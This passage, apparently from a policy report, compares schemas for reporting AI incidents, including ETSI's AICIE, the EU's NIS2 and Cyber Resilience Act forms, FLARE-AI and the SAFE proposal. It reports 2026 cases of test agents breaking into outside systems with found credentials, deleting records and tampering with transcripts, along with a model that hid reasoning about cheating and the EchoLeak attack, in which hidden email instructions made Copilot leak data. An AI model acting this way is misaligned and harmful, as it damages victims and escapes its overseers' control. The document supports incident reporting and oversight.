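Supporters of a general form can reply that it was meant to hold only the common core of a report. A security report could add a second container with the attack path, the agent's permissions and other technical details, while a report on a medical device would add a different one. ETSI designed AICIE for this and has named a security container as the third part of the standard. Garris similarly describes the ISO draft as a complement to CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ISO draft would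 cover the AI system and the harm, and the security frameworks would cover the rest.

This answers the complaint about the attack path well, because a general form does not need that field if a specialised one has it. It also fits NIST's plans as Raunak and Cihon describe them. Those plans include one set of guidance for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction, and both could use the same core record.

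The reply does not address faults in the core itself. Suppose Hugging Face had filed a core record on 16 July and OpenAI had filed its own record, with a security container attached, after discovering the link on 20 July. A regulator would need to know that both records described the same intrusion. The first part of AICIE defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the Common Container has no field for it. The regulator would have to match the records by their titles, descriptions and perhaps dates, and a program that failed to match them would count two incidents.

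A resource record in the directory shows that a repository exists, but it has no dedicated field for the kind of container the repository uses. So a program searching for security incidents would have to open each repository or rely on the optional notes.

A security container could have its own mandatory fields for the developer and the date. Security reports would then be comparable, but only through that container, and the core would add little. It would be simpler to put an identifier and the conditional rule for developers in the core, where every container could use them.

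The proposal on BSI's website sets a narrower purpose for the general form. The form is meant to produce comparable data across countries, but the proposal states that the framework is not designed for "post-market surveillance, evaluation, or monitoring" and does not aim to prove that an AI system caused an incident. Ranking developers by their incidents is a form of evaluation, and it usually depends on knowing whose system was responsible. A regulator that used the form to rank developers would therefore be going beyond its intended use.

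### Adoption since March 2026

No regulator or AI developer appears to have adopted AICIE since ETSI published it, and ETSI does not appear to have revised it. The ISO version is a working group's draft, according to ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, and has to pass through three more draft stages before publication.

India has moved faster with a schema for one sector. In April 2026, the Government of India (2026) notified a standard for AI incident databases in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure under its Telecommunications Act. The standard comes from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, where Agarwal works, and its title closely follows that of Agarwal and Nene's paper. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the centre planned to start with telecoms, extend the standard to other sectors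 later and promote it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The draft put learning from incidents ahead of punishing those who report them.

In June 2026, India also sent the ITU a revised proposal for an AI incident schema specifically for cable broadband networks (ITU, 2026). ETSI had told another ITU study group about its general format in August 2025, according to ITU's *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI* (2025). Unless the two groups coordinate, the ITU could end up with a cable schema that does not match AICIE, the kind of fragmentation a common form was supposed to prevent.

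## The case for a separate record for security and agent incidents

A general form works for accidents, but publishing the details of an attack may help the next attacker. *When it comes to AI incidents* describes how cybersecurity teams deal with this problem. A team can warn everyone about a weakness that attackers already know, but it has good reason to keep a little-known weakness secret until developers have repaired the affected systems. To choose, the team needs to know how an attacker could exploit the weakness, which a general form does not cover.

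The article recommends adding fields to the OECD form, such as the type of vulnerability, that would be mandatory only for security incidents. The alternative is to flag security incidents and handle them in a parallel process. Either approach must allow a safety report to be converted into a security report, because a reporter may not know at first whether an accident has exposed a vulnerability.

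The article treats security incidents as intentional harm by an attacker and other AI incidents as accidents. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit this division well, because an intruder was involved but apparently no person intended the attack. A record for attacks on AI systems would therefore leave out some of the most important cases. Researchers have developed a different record design for harm that agents cause.

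### A taxonomy for attacks on AI systems

In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) proposed a taxonomy of 30 fields for attacks on AI systems. They interviewed 12 experts, combined the results with existing methods for documenting AI models, and revised the fields over several rounds. They also tried out the taxonomy by tagging incidents with it.

In June 2024, they had compared nine collections of incidents and vulnerabilities and considered only one, with 32 incidents, to be focused on AI security. Most of the others relied on research papers and news reports, which rarely describe the defences a company had in place. The taxonomy has fields for these defences, as the following selection shows.

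| Field | What the reporter enters | Example from Bieringer and colleagues, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Defences in use, their settings, and whether the attacker got around them | Training on manipulated examples, using 10% of the dataset |
| Fail-safe measures | Anything that limited the harm | The system fell back on a human |
| Regulatory violation | The law, standard or policy breached | EU AI Act |
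| Resulting harm | Type of harm and who suffered it | Spoiled food and some broken devices after a fridge's AI malfunctioned |
| Security impact | Effect on the AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Manipulated samples passed as vehicles, which harmed integrity |
| Generalisation | Whether other AI systems may be vulnerable | Systems that rely on the same dataset |
| Links | The same or similar cases in other databases | A related entry in the AI Incident Database |

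The field for security measures would be very useful for comparing developers, since it includes the settings and whether the defence failed. But the sample answer is free text, so two companies could describe the same defence in different words. Bieringer and colleagues want the record to be machine-readable but leave much of the work of making it so to implementers.

Their definition would also distort comparisons between developers. They define an AI security incident as something that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. They include vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming usually harms nobody, so it's unclear how its results meet the harm requirement. If these results do count, a developer that tests its models more thoroughly will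 report more incidents. The authors accept that a stricter definition may be needed.

A later version, from 2025, focuses less on the list of fields and more on why ordinary vulnerability reporting suits AI poorly. A typical CVE entry describes a software bug that the vendor can fix, but nearly all AI models have known weaknesses, many with no reliable fix. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that reports should record which weaknesses attackers are actually exploiting.

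The usual practice of giving a vendor time to fix a bug before publishing it also does not work if there is no fix. The 2025 version suggests that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give developers time to restrict access or add other protections.

An attacker can often reach the same goal by conventional hacking or by exploiting the AI. To steal a model, for example, they can copy its file from a server, or query the model many times and train an imitation on the answers. These two failures have different remedies, so the report has to describe the attacker's steps, not just record "model stolen".

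The danger of a flaw also depends on how the system is used. A vision system that confuses red and green is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout, where it might misidentify an apple. The 2025 version therefore recommends recording both a system's intended and actual uses.

This version is more cautious about the fields, because there is little experience to show which ones are the necessary minimum. It also discusses agents, which the original taxonomy left out. An agent may produce a harmful output without any malicious input, because of a situation it reached by itself. It may also contain several models, which makes the cause harder to find. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no reporting procedure that captured the variety of settings in which agents operate.

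### ETSI's security container

ETSI also concluded that one record would not be enough. While preparing AICIE, ETSI found a "basic bifurcation" between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security.

ETSI does not appear to have published the third part of its standard, the *AICIE Security Container*. In June 2026, the responsible ETSI committee's web page, *TC SAI*, listed the first two parts but not the third. The published parts give the third part's title but not its fields or publication date.

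The title leaves open whether the container would cover attacks by agents as well as attacks on AI systems. The committee works on both protecting AI from attack and countering threats from AI, so either scope would fit its remit. If ETSI includes only attacks on AI, OpenAI would have to describe the Hugging Face intrusion in the general container, which has no field for the attack path.

### A framework for incidents that agents cause

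*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for analyzing harm that involves agents. The framework draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's error to the conditions and company decisions behind it. It divides the causes of an agent incident into three classes.

System factors are part of the agent wherever it runs. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had caused the problem in combination.

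Contextual factors come from the particular situation. The task may be unclear, the agent may have access to more tools than it needs, or a web page may contain malicious instructions.

Cognitive errors are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook a function that already exists (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions need recurring billing (understanding), choose an insecure way to collect card details (decision-making), or forget to handle failed payments (action). Ezell and colleagues stress that the term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

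An incident can have causes in all three classes. Anthropic could therefore have recorded the open internet connection as a contextual factor and later added the models' recklessness as a cognitive error, without replacing its first finding.

The classes are less suitable for counting. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that some causes fit more than one class, and advise investigators to choose the one that best helps them find a remedy. This advice suits engineers, but two companies could follow it and classify the same fault differently, so a regulator would need stricter rules before comparing their totals.

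### What to report and what to keep

Identifying these causes requires far more information than most incident forms collect. Ezell and colleagues divide this information between a report and a fuller set of records that the developer keeps in case investigators ask for them.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user IDs |
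| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation records, a log of changes, and secure access to the system where the severity justifies it |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, services reached, access requirements | Actions attempted, data returned, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

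Complete activity logs include the user's prompts, any web pages the agent read, and its written reasoning. Scaffolding logs also matter, because a filter may have blocked a warning or let a malicious instruction through. Investigators may also need the same model version and settings to reconstruct an incident.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They don't specify how long the initial period should be. As an example of existing practice, they cite Anthropic's 2025 policy for organisations, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules. They suggest keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases or reads weapons-related content.

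The 2026 incidents show why the longer period matters. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts, and OpenAI's notice about the Medicare access also came well after 30 days. Tests in which agents practise hacking belong among the riskier settings. A schema could also include the date the developer plans to delete its logs, so that a regulator knows how long it has to request them.

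Some business customers have agreements under which the AI provider stores none of their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases. As a partial remedy, they propose limiting who qualifies for such agreements, which could reduce some kinds of misuse.

### The EchoLeak case

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it.

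The public information points to all three classes of cause. The system factor was that the scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input and to stop confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have misclassified the hidden commands as the user's request, or it may have identified them as something else and followed them anyway.

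The remedy could depend on which of these happened. Marking outside text more clearly might help a model that confuses it with the user's instructions, but would do less for a model that already recognises the difference. Ezell and colleagues would want to see the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of Microsoft's defences and fix. Microsoft's public advisory did not include these.

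Even the reasoning may not show what the agent believed, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A field for what the agent believed should therefore name the evidence, so that a regulator can tell whether the entry is a quotation from the transcript or a finding based on tests.

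### Combining the two designs for the 2026 incidents

EchoLeak fits both designs, because an outsider attacked the agent, which then leaked the data. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy would record the loss of confidentiality, the defences and the risk to similar products. Ezell and colleagues' framework would add an explanation of why Copilot complied.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how the taxonomy and the framework differ. The taxonomy covers damage to the AI system, but the intrusion damaged Hugging Face's servers, not OpenAI's models. On a strict reading, one of the most serious incidents of 2026 would therefore not count as an AI security incident. The framework covers the agents' behaviour much better, but its information lists mainly describe the agent and its tools and, apart from records of those tools, have no clear place for damage to a victim organisation. A record for the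 2026 incidents would need fields from both.

| Field | Design | Why the 2026 incidents need it |
|---|---|---|
| Security impact, extended to the victim's systems | Bieringer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 copied data and deleted records, which are losses of confidentiality and integrity. |
| Security measures and whether they failed | Bieringer and colleagues | OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's models found a connection already open. |
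| Generalisation | Bieringer and colleagues | Irregular described its incidents with four developers as the same issue. |
| Links to other incidents | Bieringer and colleagues | OpenAI and Hugging Face reported the same intrusion separately. |
| Exact model and system version | Ezell and colleagues | Google's public account named only "Gemini". |
| Prompts and task | Ezell and colleagues | Anthropic's instructions described the exercise as a simulation. |
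| Tools and how the agent gained access | Ezell and colleagues | OpenAI's agents used credentials that they had found online. |
| Reasoning and actions | Ezell and colleagues | Investigators need to know whether a model recognised its target as real. |

The security impact field needs the biggest change. It should name the damaged system, because an agent hijacked through prompt injection has its own integrity compromised and may also harm another company. A regulator could use the remaining fields largely as they are, but would have to replace some free text with closed lists.

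### Flaws, incidents and incompatible forms

Forms for reporting problems with AI already vary widely in length, and adding a separate record could make this worse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had from seven fields, on OpenAI's form at Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security bugs, to 53, on the form for MITRE ATLAS. The number of required fields ranged from four on OpenAI's form to between 18 and 20 on that of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

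Some of the forms accept only vulnerabilities, others accept only incidents, and several use their own categories of harm. Most ask for the model's name, but they don't ask in a standard format for its version or the product through which the person used it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details because a model such as Claude is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

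Many of these forms are for reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A prompt that defeats the safeguards of five models is a flaw, even if nobody has misused it. If criminals then use the prompt against ten companies, that one flaw could lead to ten incidents. Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak an incident, but under these definitions it would be only a flaw unless someone had used it against a victim.

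A regulator should count flaw reports and incidents separately. The number of flaw reports depends partly on how many people are looking, so a developer that pays researchers to find bugs may receive more reports than one that doesn't. The difference would be little evidence of which developer's models had harmed more organisations. But flaw reports can reveal a shared cause, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, before more incidents occur.

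FLARE-AI is Longpre and colleagues' own attempt to make the forms compatible. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report problems wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions relevant to the case. FLARE-AI can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security bodies and databases.

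The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the flaw has already caused harm, which separates incidents from other reports. Another is whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw. The third is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which the form directs to the appropriate authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The question about bad intent could work poorly for incidents involving agents. Someone reporting the Hugging Face intrusion might answer no, because no human attacker was involved, and the form would then skip the questions about malicious actors. It would be safer to ask whether any person or agent had gained unauthorised access, whatever the intent.

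FLARE-AI would not be enough for a regulator. Longpre and colleagues present it as a way to coordinate reports, not as a tool for legal compliance. They tested early versions with security researchers, who asked for changes such as an "unknown" option, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Its most useful idea for a regulator is the conditional form, which could add security questions to a common core without creating a thirteenth separate system.

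### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

A detailed record takes time to write, and AI could produce a very large number of incidents. Bieringer and colleagues point out that an attack may consist of a single input, and that researchers know dozens or even hundreds of ways to create such inputs. Engineers, lawyers and communications staff usually work on each cybersecurity incident, but they could not handle that many. Bieringer and colleagues propose reusing existing documentation, such as developers' published model cards, and having software check the reports.

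That makes a form less work to fill in, but companies still have to store and search the logs. Anthropic's search of its transcripts shows that a large developer can do this with help from its own models. Smaller companies may struggle, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reporting may favour larger organisations. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring the full set of fields only when an agent has gained unauthorised access or a victim has suffered damage.

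Privacy is a harder problem, because logs may contain personal messages, location data or a customer's confidential files. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the complete version for investigators. They acknowledge that if only a few officials can read the complete logs, nobody else can check their conclusions, and the officials may lack the expertise to analyse an AI incident. They therefore suggest publishing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends. They also want clearer rules on liability, since companies may avoid documenting incidents if they don't know how others could use the records against them.

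Companies may also refuse to share a model or its training data because these are trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the cause of an incident on a different model. For instance, if a particular string makes a company's chatbot repeat sensitive training data, the company could show the same effect on a public model. A trusted independent organisation would check the demonstration and hide the company's identity. This approach depends on finding the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues say may be hard or even impossible.

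The method would be hard to apply to the 2026 break-ins. A public model might lack the hacking ability of OpenAI's unreleased one, so its failure to repeat the attack would prove little. Ezell and colleagues suggest instead letting investigators examine the original model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. The British and American AI safety institutes had similar access when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

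Most of the fields needed to compare developers would reveal much less than that. Readers could learn little about how a company trained its model from the model's version, the safeguards in force or the damage to a victim. Even an investigation into causes may not require the most valuable secrets. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face intrusion using transcripts and the agents' messages, which suggests that investigators can learn a lot from logs alone.

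## The case for extending the EU's existing cybersecurity forms

Many organisations in the EU already have to report serious cyberattacks, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Adding a few questions about AI to the existing forms may be the fastest way to collect comparable data, because the forms are already mandatory. Companies can be fined for ignoring the NIS2 directive or the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, whereas FLARE-AI is voluntary and ETSI's AICIE has no known users.

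The reports also go to people who know how to handle them. In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), six governments point out that national incident response teams (CSIRTs) know the sectors in their own countries and have earned companies' trust over many years. A new AI incident database would start without that trust. CSIRTs also help victims recover, which gives companies a reason to contact them early.

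Extending the forms would also spare companies another report. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of a cloud provider that loses customer data in a ransomware attack and has to notify both cybersecurity and data protection authorities. If the provider has no main establishment in the EU, it may have to contact up to 16 data protection authorities in Germany alone. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, wants a single portal with one harmonised template for reporting under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and several other laws.

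### How the two systems work

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. They report significant incidents to a national CSIRT or another national authority. According to an ENISA infographic, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or damage to people or other organisations. A company active in several countries may have to report in each of them, although Article 26 of the directive assigns cloud providers and some other digital companies to the country of their main EU establishment.

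Each member state has had its own NIS2 form. The common templates agreed in May 2026 are meant to replace these, and the European Commission plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act, a detailed rule it can adopt under an existing law. Ropes & Gray cautioned that it was not yet known how detailed the templates would be or how companies would submit them. The implementing act would be a good opportunity to add questions about AI, since every member state would then have to use them.

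The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect data or functions. It is a different category from the AI Act's "serious incident".

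The deadlines are almost the same under both laws. The table compares what Article 23 of NIS2 requires with the fields that ENISA's platform requires for a severe incident.

| Stage | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts, and whether other countries could be affected | Type of notification, title, summary, manufacturer, product, version, time of awareness, and whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
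| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | First assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the attack if available | Nature of the incident, first assessment, measures taken, and measures that users can take |
| Within a month of the 72-hour notification | Full description, severity, impact, likely cause and countermeasures | Full description of severity and impact, likely cause and countermeasures |

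For an actively exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. A manufacturer files only one notification per event, even if it has several EU subsidiaries, and sends it to the CSIRT in the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. An American developer with no EU establishment would notify the CSIRT in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, of its importer, its distributor or most of its users.

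ENISA receives much more detailed information under the Cyber Resilience Act than under NIS2. ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance* (2026) explains that the agency gets every 24-hour warning at the same time as the national CSIRT, and normally gets the two later reports automatically. But for an actively exploited vulnerability, a manufacturer can invoke exceptional circumstances, for example if spreading the details would create an imminent security risk. ENISA then receives only partial information until the CSIRT releases the rest. CSIRTs in other countries get nothing until the first CSIRT forwards the report manually.

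Under NIS2, national authorities send ENISA a summary every three months, with anonymised and aggregated data on significant incidents. Even if every victim named the developer of the agent that attacked it, ENISA would not see those names unless the summaries broke the totals down by developer.

### Where an AI incident would fit on ENISA's form

ENISA (2026) publishes a table of the platform's fields. The 5 September version lists 38, of which a severe incident report uses 27. The fields most relevant to an AI incident are below, along with one that appears only in vulnerability reports.

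| Field | What it could hold | Format | When required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Attack path | Up to 255 characters | Never |
| General information about the incident | Attack path, impact | Up to 4,000 characters | 72 hours |
| Detailed description of severity | Attack path, impact, cause | Up to 4,000 characters | Final report |
| Detailed description of impact | Impact | Up to 4,000 characters | Final report |
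| Suspected unlawful or malicious acts | Cause | Yes, no or unknown | 24 hours |
| Type of threat or root cause | Cause | Category and explanation, up to 255 characters | Final report |
| Malicious actor (vulnerabilities only) | Who carried out the attack | Up to 100 characters | Final report, if known |

None of the 38 fields records whether an AI agent was involved or who developed its model. The platform fills in the manufacturer's name from the reporting company's account, so the developer would appear there only if it made the affected product. A model built into someone else's product could be named in the optional field for the affected component, but that field is for the part that failed or was attacked, so naming an attacking agent's model there would be misleading.

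The forms also have no suitable field for the attack path. The attack vector field is optional at every stage and limited to 255 characters, too few for OpenAI's minute-by-minute account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Under ENISA's instructions, manufacturers describe the sequence of events only in the severity field, along with the evidence, root cause, recovery status and several other details. The sample answer for that field is a single line stating that the impact was limited, so a company that copied it would produce a very different report from one that followed the instructions.

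Impact gets more space, but it is also free text with no fixed units. Only eight of the 27 fields are simple choices from a list, and most of these concern the product, such as its legal category or whether its support period has ended.

One of the eight questions is about unlawful or malicious acts, and it is as hard to answer for an agent as FLARE-AI's question about bad intent. ENISA advises answering yes if the evidence indicates intentional unlawful or malicious activity, and no if the event was not malicious. If an agent in a developer's test broke into a router manufacturer's update server and added malicious code to an update, the manufacturer could defend either answer. The EU's older *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (European Commission, 2018) has the same problem. Its root causes are system failures, natural phenomena, human errors, malicious actions and third-party failures,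 and the manufacturer could make a case for any of these except natural phenomena.

For vulnerabilities, the meaning of "malicious" determines whether a report is required at all. If a test agent used an unknown flaw in the router to get into a customer's network, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the agent was a malicious actor. If it decided not, it might report nothing, even though a criminal could use the same flaw. The Commission could clarify that unauthorised use by an agent counts, whatever the developer intended.

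ENISA's form handles dates better than AICIE, with an optional field for when the incident happened and a required one for when the manufacturer became aware of it. A regulator could use the two dates to calculate how long the incident went unnoticed. In September, however, the platform still labelled the second field as the date of detection, and ENISA planned to rename it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI might have entered 27 June under the old label and 20 July under the new one.

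The form also allows some facts to be unknown at first. The platform copies most answers from one stage to the next, and the manufacturer can update them. But the platform locks the record after the final report. If Anthropic had filed a final report before revising its account of what caused its incidents, it could not have corrected the record. A schema used to compare developers should therefore allow dated corrections after the final report.

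The platform has no programming interface, so companies have to enter everything through the website. That is manageable for rare events but would be tedious for a developer reporting dozens. ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November and, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, is still updating the documentation, so some of the September fields may have changed.

### Which AI developers and products are covered

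Neither law covers a company simply because it develops AI models. The sectors listed in NIS2 do not include model development, but some developers are covered through their other businesses, as Google is through cloud computing. It is less clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic becomes a cloud provider by selling access to a model over the internet, because NIS2 defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, and a model may not fit that description.

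Coverage under the Cyber Resilience Act depends more on the product than on the sector. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists mobile apps and operating systems as examples of covered products, so a chatbot app on sale in the EU would qualify. The servers behind the app can qualify too. Article 3(2) of the *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) includes remote data processing if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A chatbot app cannot answer questions without the developer's model, so the model would probably count as part of the product.

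The result may differ if another company builds an app on the same model. That company did not design the model, so the model would probably not count as part of its product. An unreleased model in an internal test is even less likely to be covered by the Act, because the developer has not put it on the market.

The main cases therefore work out roughly as follows, assuming that each victim belongs to a sector that NIS2 covers.

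| Event | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use prompt injection to steal data through a developer's chatbot app | The developer reports if it is in a listed sector and the incident is significant | The developer reports an actively exploited vulnerability |
| Criminals use a chatbot to attack a bank | The bank reports if the incident is significant | The developer probably has no duty, unless the criminals exploited a flaw in the chatbot |
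| An agent in an internal test breaks into a hospital | The hospital reports if the incident is significant | The developer has no duty |
| The same agent fails to get in | Nobody has to report | Nobody has to report |

The Cyber Resilience Act works best when an AI product is the target of an attack. Even then, it does not require reports of flaws that only researchers have found, so Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak as an actively exploited vulnerability if nobody had used it against a real victim. Reporting near misses is voluntary under both laws, and ENISA's platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. AISI's case, in which a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, therefore could not currently be reported there.

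### When only the victim has to report

Suppose the agent in the third row copies patient records and shuts down the hospital's booking system. The hospital has 24 hours to warn its national authority. The developer has no equivalent duty, even if it is also a large cloud provider, because NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents that affect their own services. The developer's services are running normally, and nobody has compromised any of its products. The AI Act may require a report to the AI Office, but that report would not go through either of these systems.

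The organisation that has to report therefore knows the least about the attacker. The hospital can describe the damage well and may be able to work out how the intruder got into its network, but it does not know the agent's task, its model version or which safeguards were off. It may not even know that the intruder was an AI. Extending the form would help only if the developer gave the hospital this information.

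Victims would sometimes learn which developer was responsible in time to report it. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible four days after its first public disclosure, well within the month that NIS2 allows for a final report. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI told the agency responsible almost three months after the access. If an organisation learns of an intrusion only from the developer, its NIS2 reporting deadline starts then, so it could name the developer in its first report. But if researchers are right that OpenAI never told RubyGems about its agents' attack, RubyGems would not have known which developer to name on the form.

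ENISA already has a suitable rule for this kind of field. Manufacturers must describe the malicious actor in the final report if they have the information, and they can state that the actor is unknown. NIS2 forms could use the same rule for an agent's developer and model version. A separate field could record whether an agent was involved, with yes, no and unknown as the options. These additions would take little effort and would not force victims to guess.

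The extended forms would still be a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that promptly told all its victims would be named in many reports, while one that kept quiet would mostly appear as "unknown". To fix this, lawmakers would have to require developers to report when their agents break into someone else's systems, since adding a field to a form cannot create that duty.

### The proposed single entry point

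In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed bringing several reporting systems together in a single EU-level entry point run by ENISA. Companies would use it to report incidents under NIS2, personal data breaches, and incidents covered by laws on financial services and critical infrastructure. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal did not yet include AI incident reporting.

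France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU reporting portal in their March 2026 paper. They argued that most organisations operate in only one or a few countries and would gain little from it. They also warned that a database of weaknesses from all 27 countries would be an attractive target, and that a portal failure could disrupt reporting across the EU. They preferred an ENISA website that would direct companies to the right national authority without collecting reports.

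The security concern is reasonable, particularly now that AI agents have broken into well-defended companies, but it applies only to where the reports are stored. For their contents, the six governments wanted common definitions, better-aligned templates and "a common set of data to notify". Countries could therefore adopt the same AI fields while keeping their own portals.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, describes a national entry point in each country, an EU information point and provisions for harmonising notifications. ENISA would develop optional open-source software for the national entry points. If that software included AI fields, it could help countries adopt them without sending every report to one database, though countries that built their own systems might leave those fields out.

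Governments asked for more time at the end of June, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October, announcing it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position replaces the EU-level entry point with national ones. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the position keeps the plans for a harmonised framework and for reporting cross-border incidents.

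Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November mentions votes on two other simplification packages but none on this one. The Commission's separate proposal in January 2026 to amend NIS2 could give lawmakers another chance to add a duty for developers. For now, companies still have to use the national NIS2 systems and ENISA's platform.

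## The case for confidential exchange and independent investigation

A form can only collect what the person filling it in knows and is willing to write down. Anthropic had to revise the cause it first gave for its incidents, and Google did not confirm its own until a newspaper asked. Some companies therefore want developers to share incident details confidentially, so that they have less to fear from being candid. Others want independent investigators to examine the evidence from the worst incidents.

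### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations formed on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, opened the draft for comment on 4 August with *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, and one of them was a victim of the 2026 break-ins.

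Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live system after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company could explain that its model had mistaken a live system for a simulation, but it would still have to report the incident.

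This rule would have covered Google's and Anthropic's break-ins, and it avoids the trouble that ENISA's form and FLARE-AI have with questions about malicious intent.

"Without authorisation" is harder to apply. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department said its systems were never compromised. Since the website exists to receive applications from the public, companies might differ on whether to report such a case.

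Members would preserve the agent's prompts, action traces and tool calls, along with its identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's newsletter article *what the evidence list actually defines* lists nine categories of evidence, including records of human approval. It warns that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see, because an event that leaves none of the listed records may never be counted as an incident. This is a risk with agents that tamper with their own transcripts, as OpenAI's did. A report should therefore state which records are missing.

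The draft sets a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on its remedies |

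The 30-day report is the main source of public information about a particular incident, but it is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expected a lawsuit could delay it for a long time. SAFE might publish tests, detection rules and recommended configurations based on the reports. These would help other companies defend themselves, but they need not reveal whose agents caused the problem.

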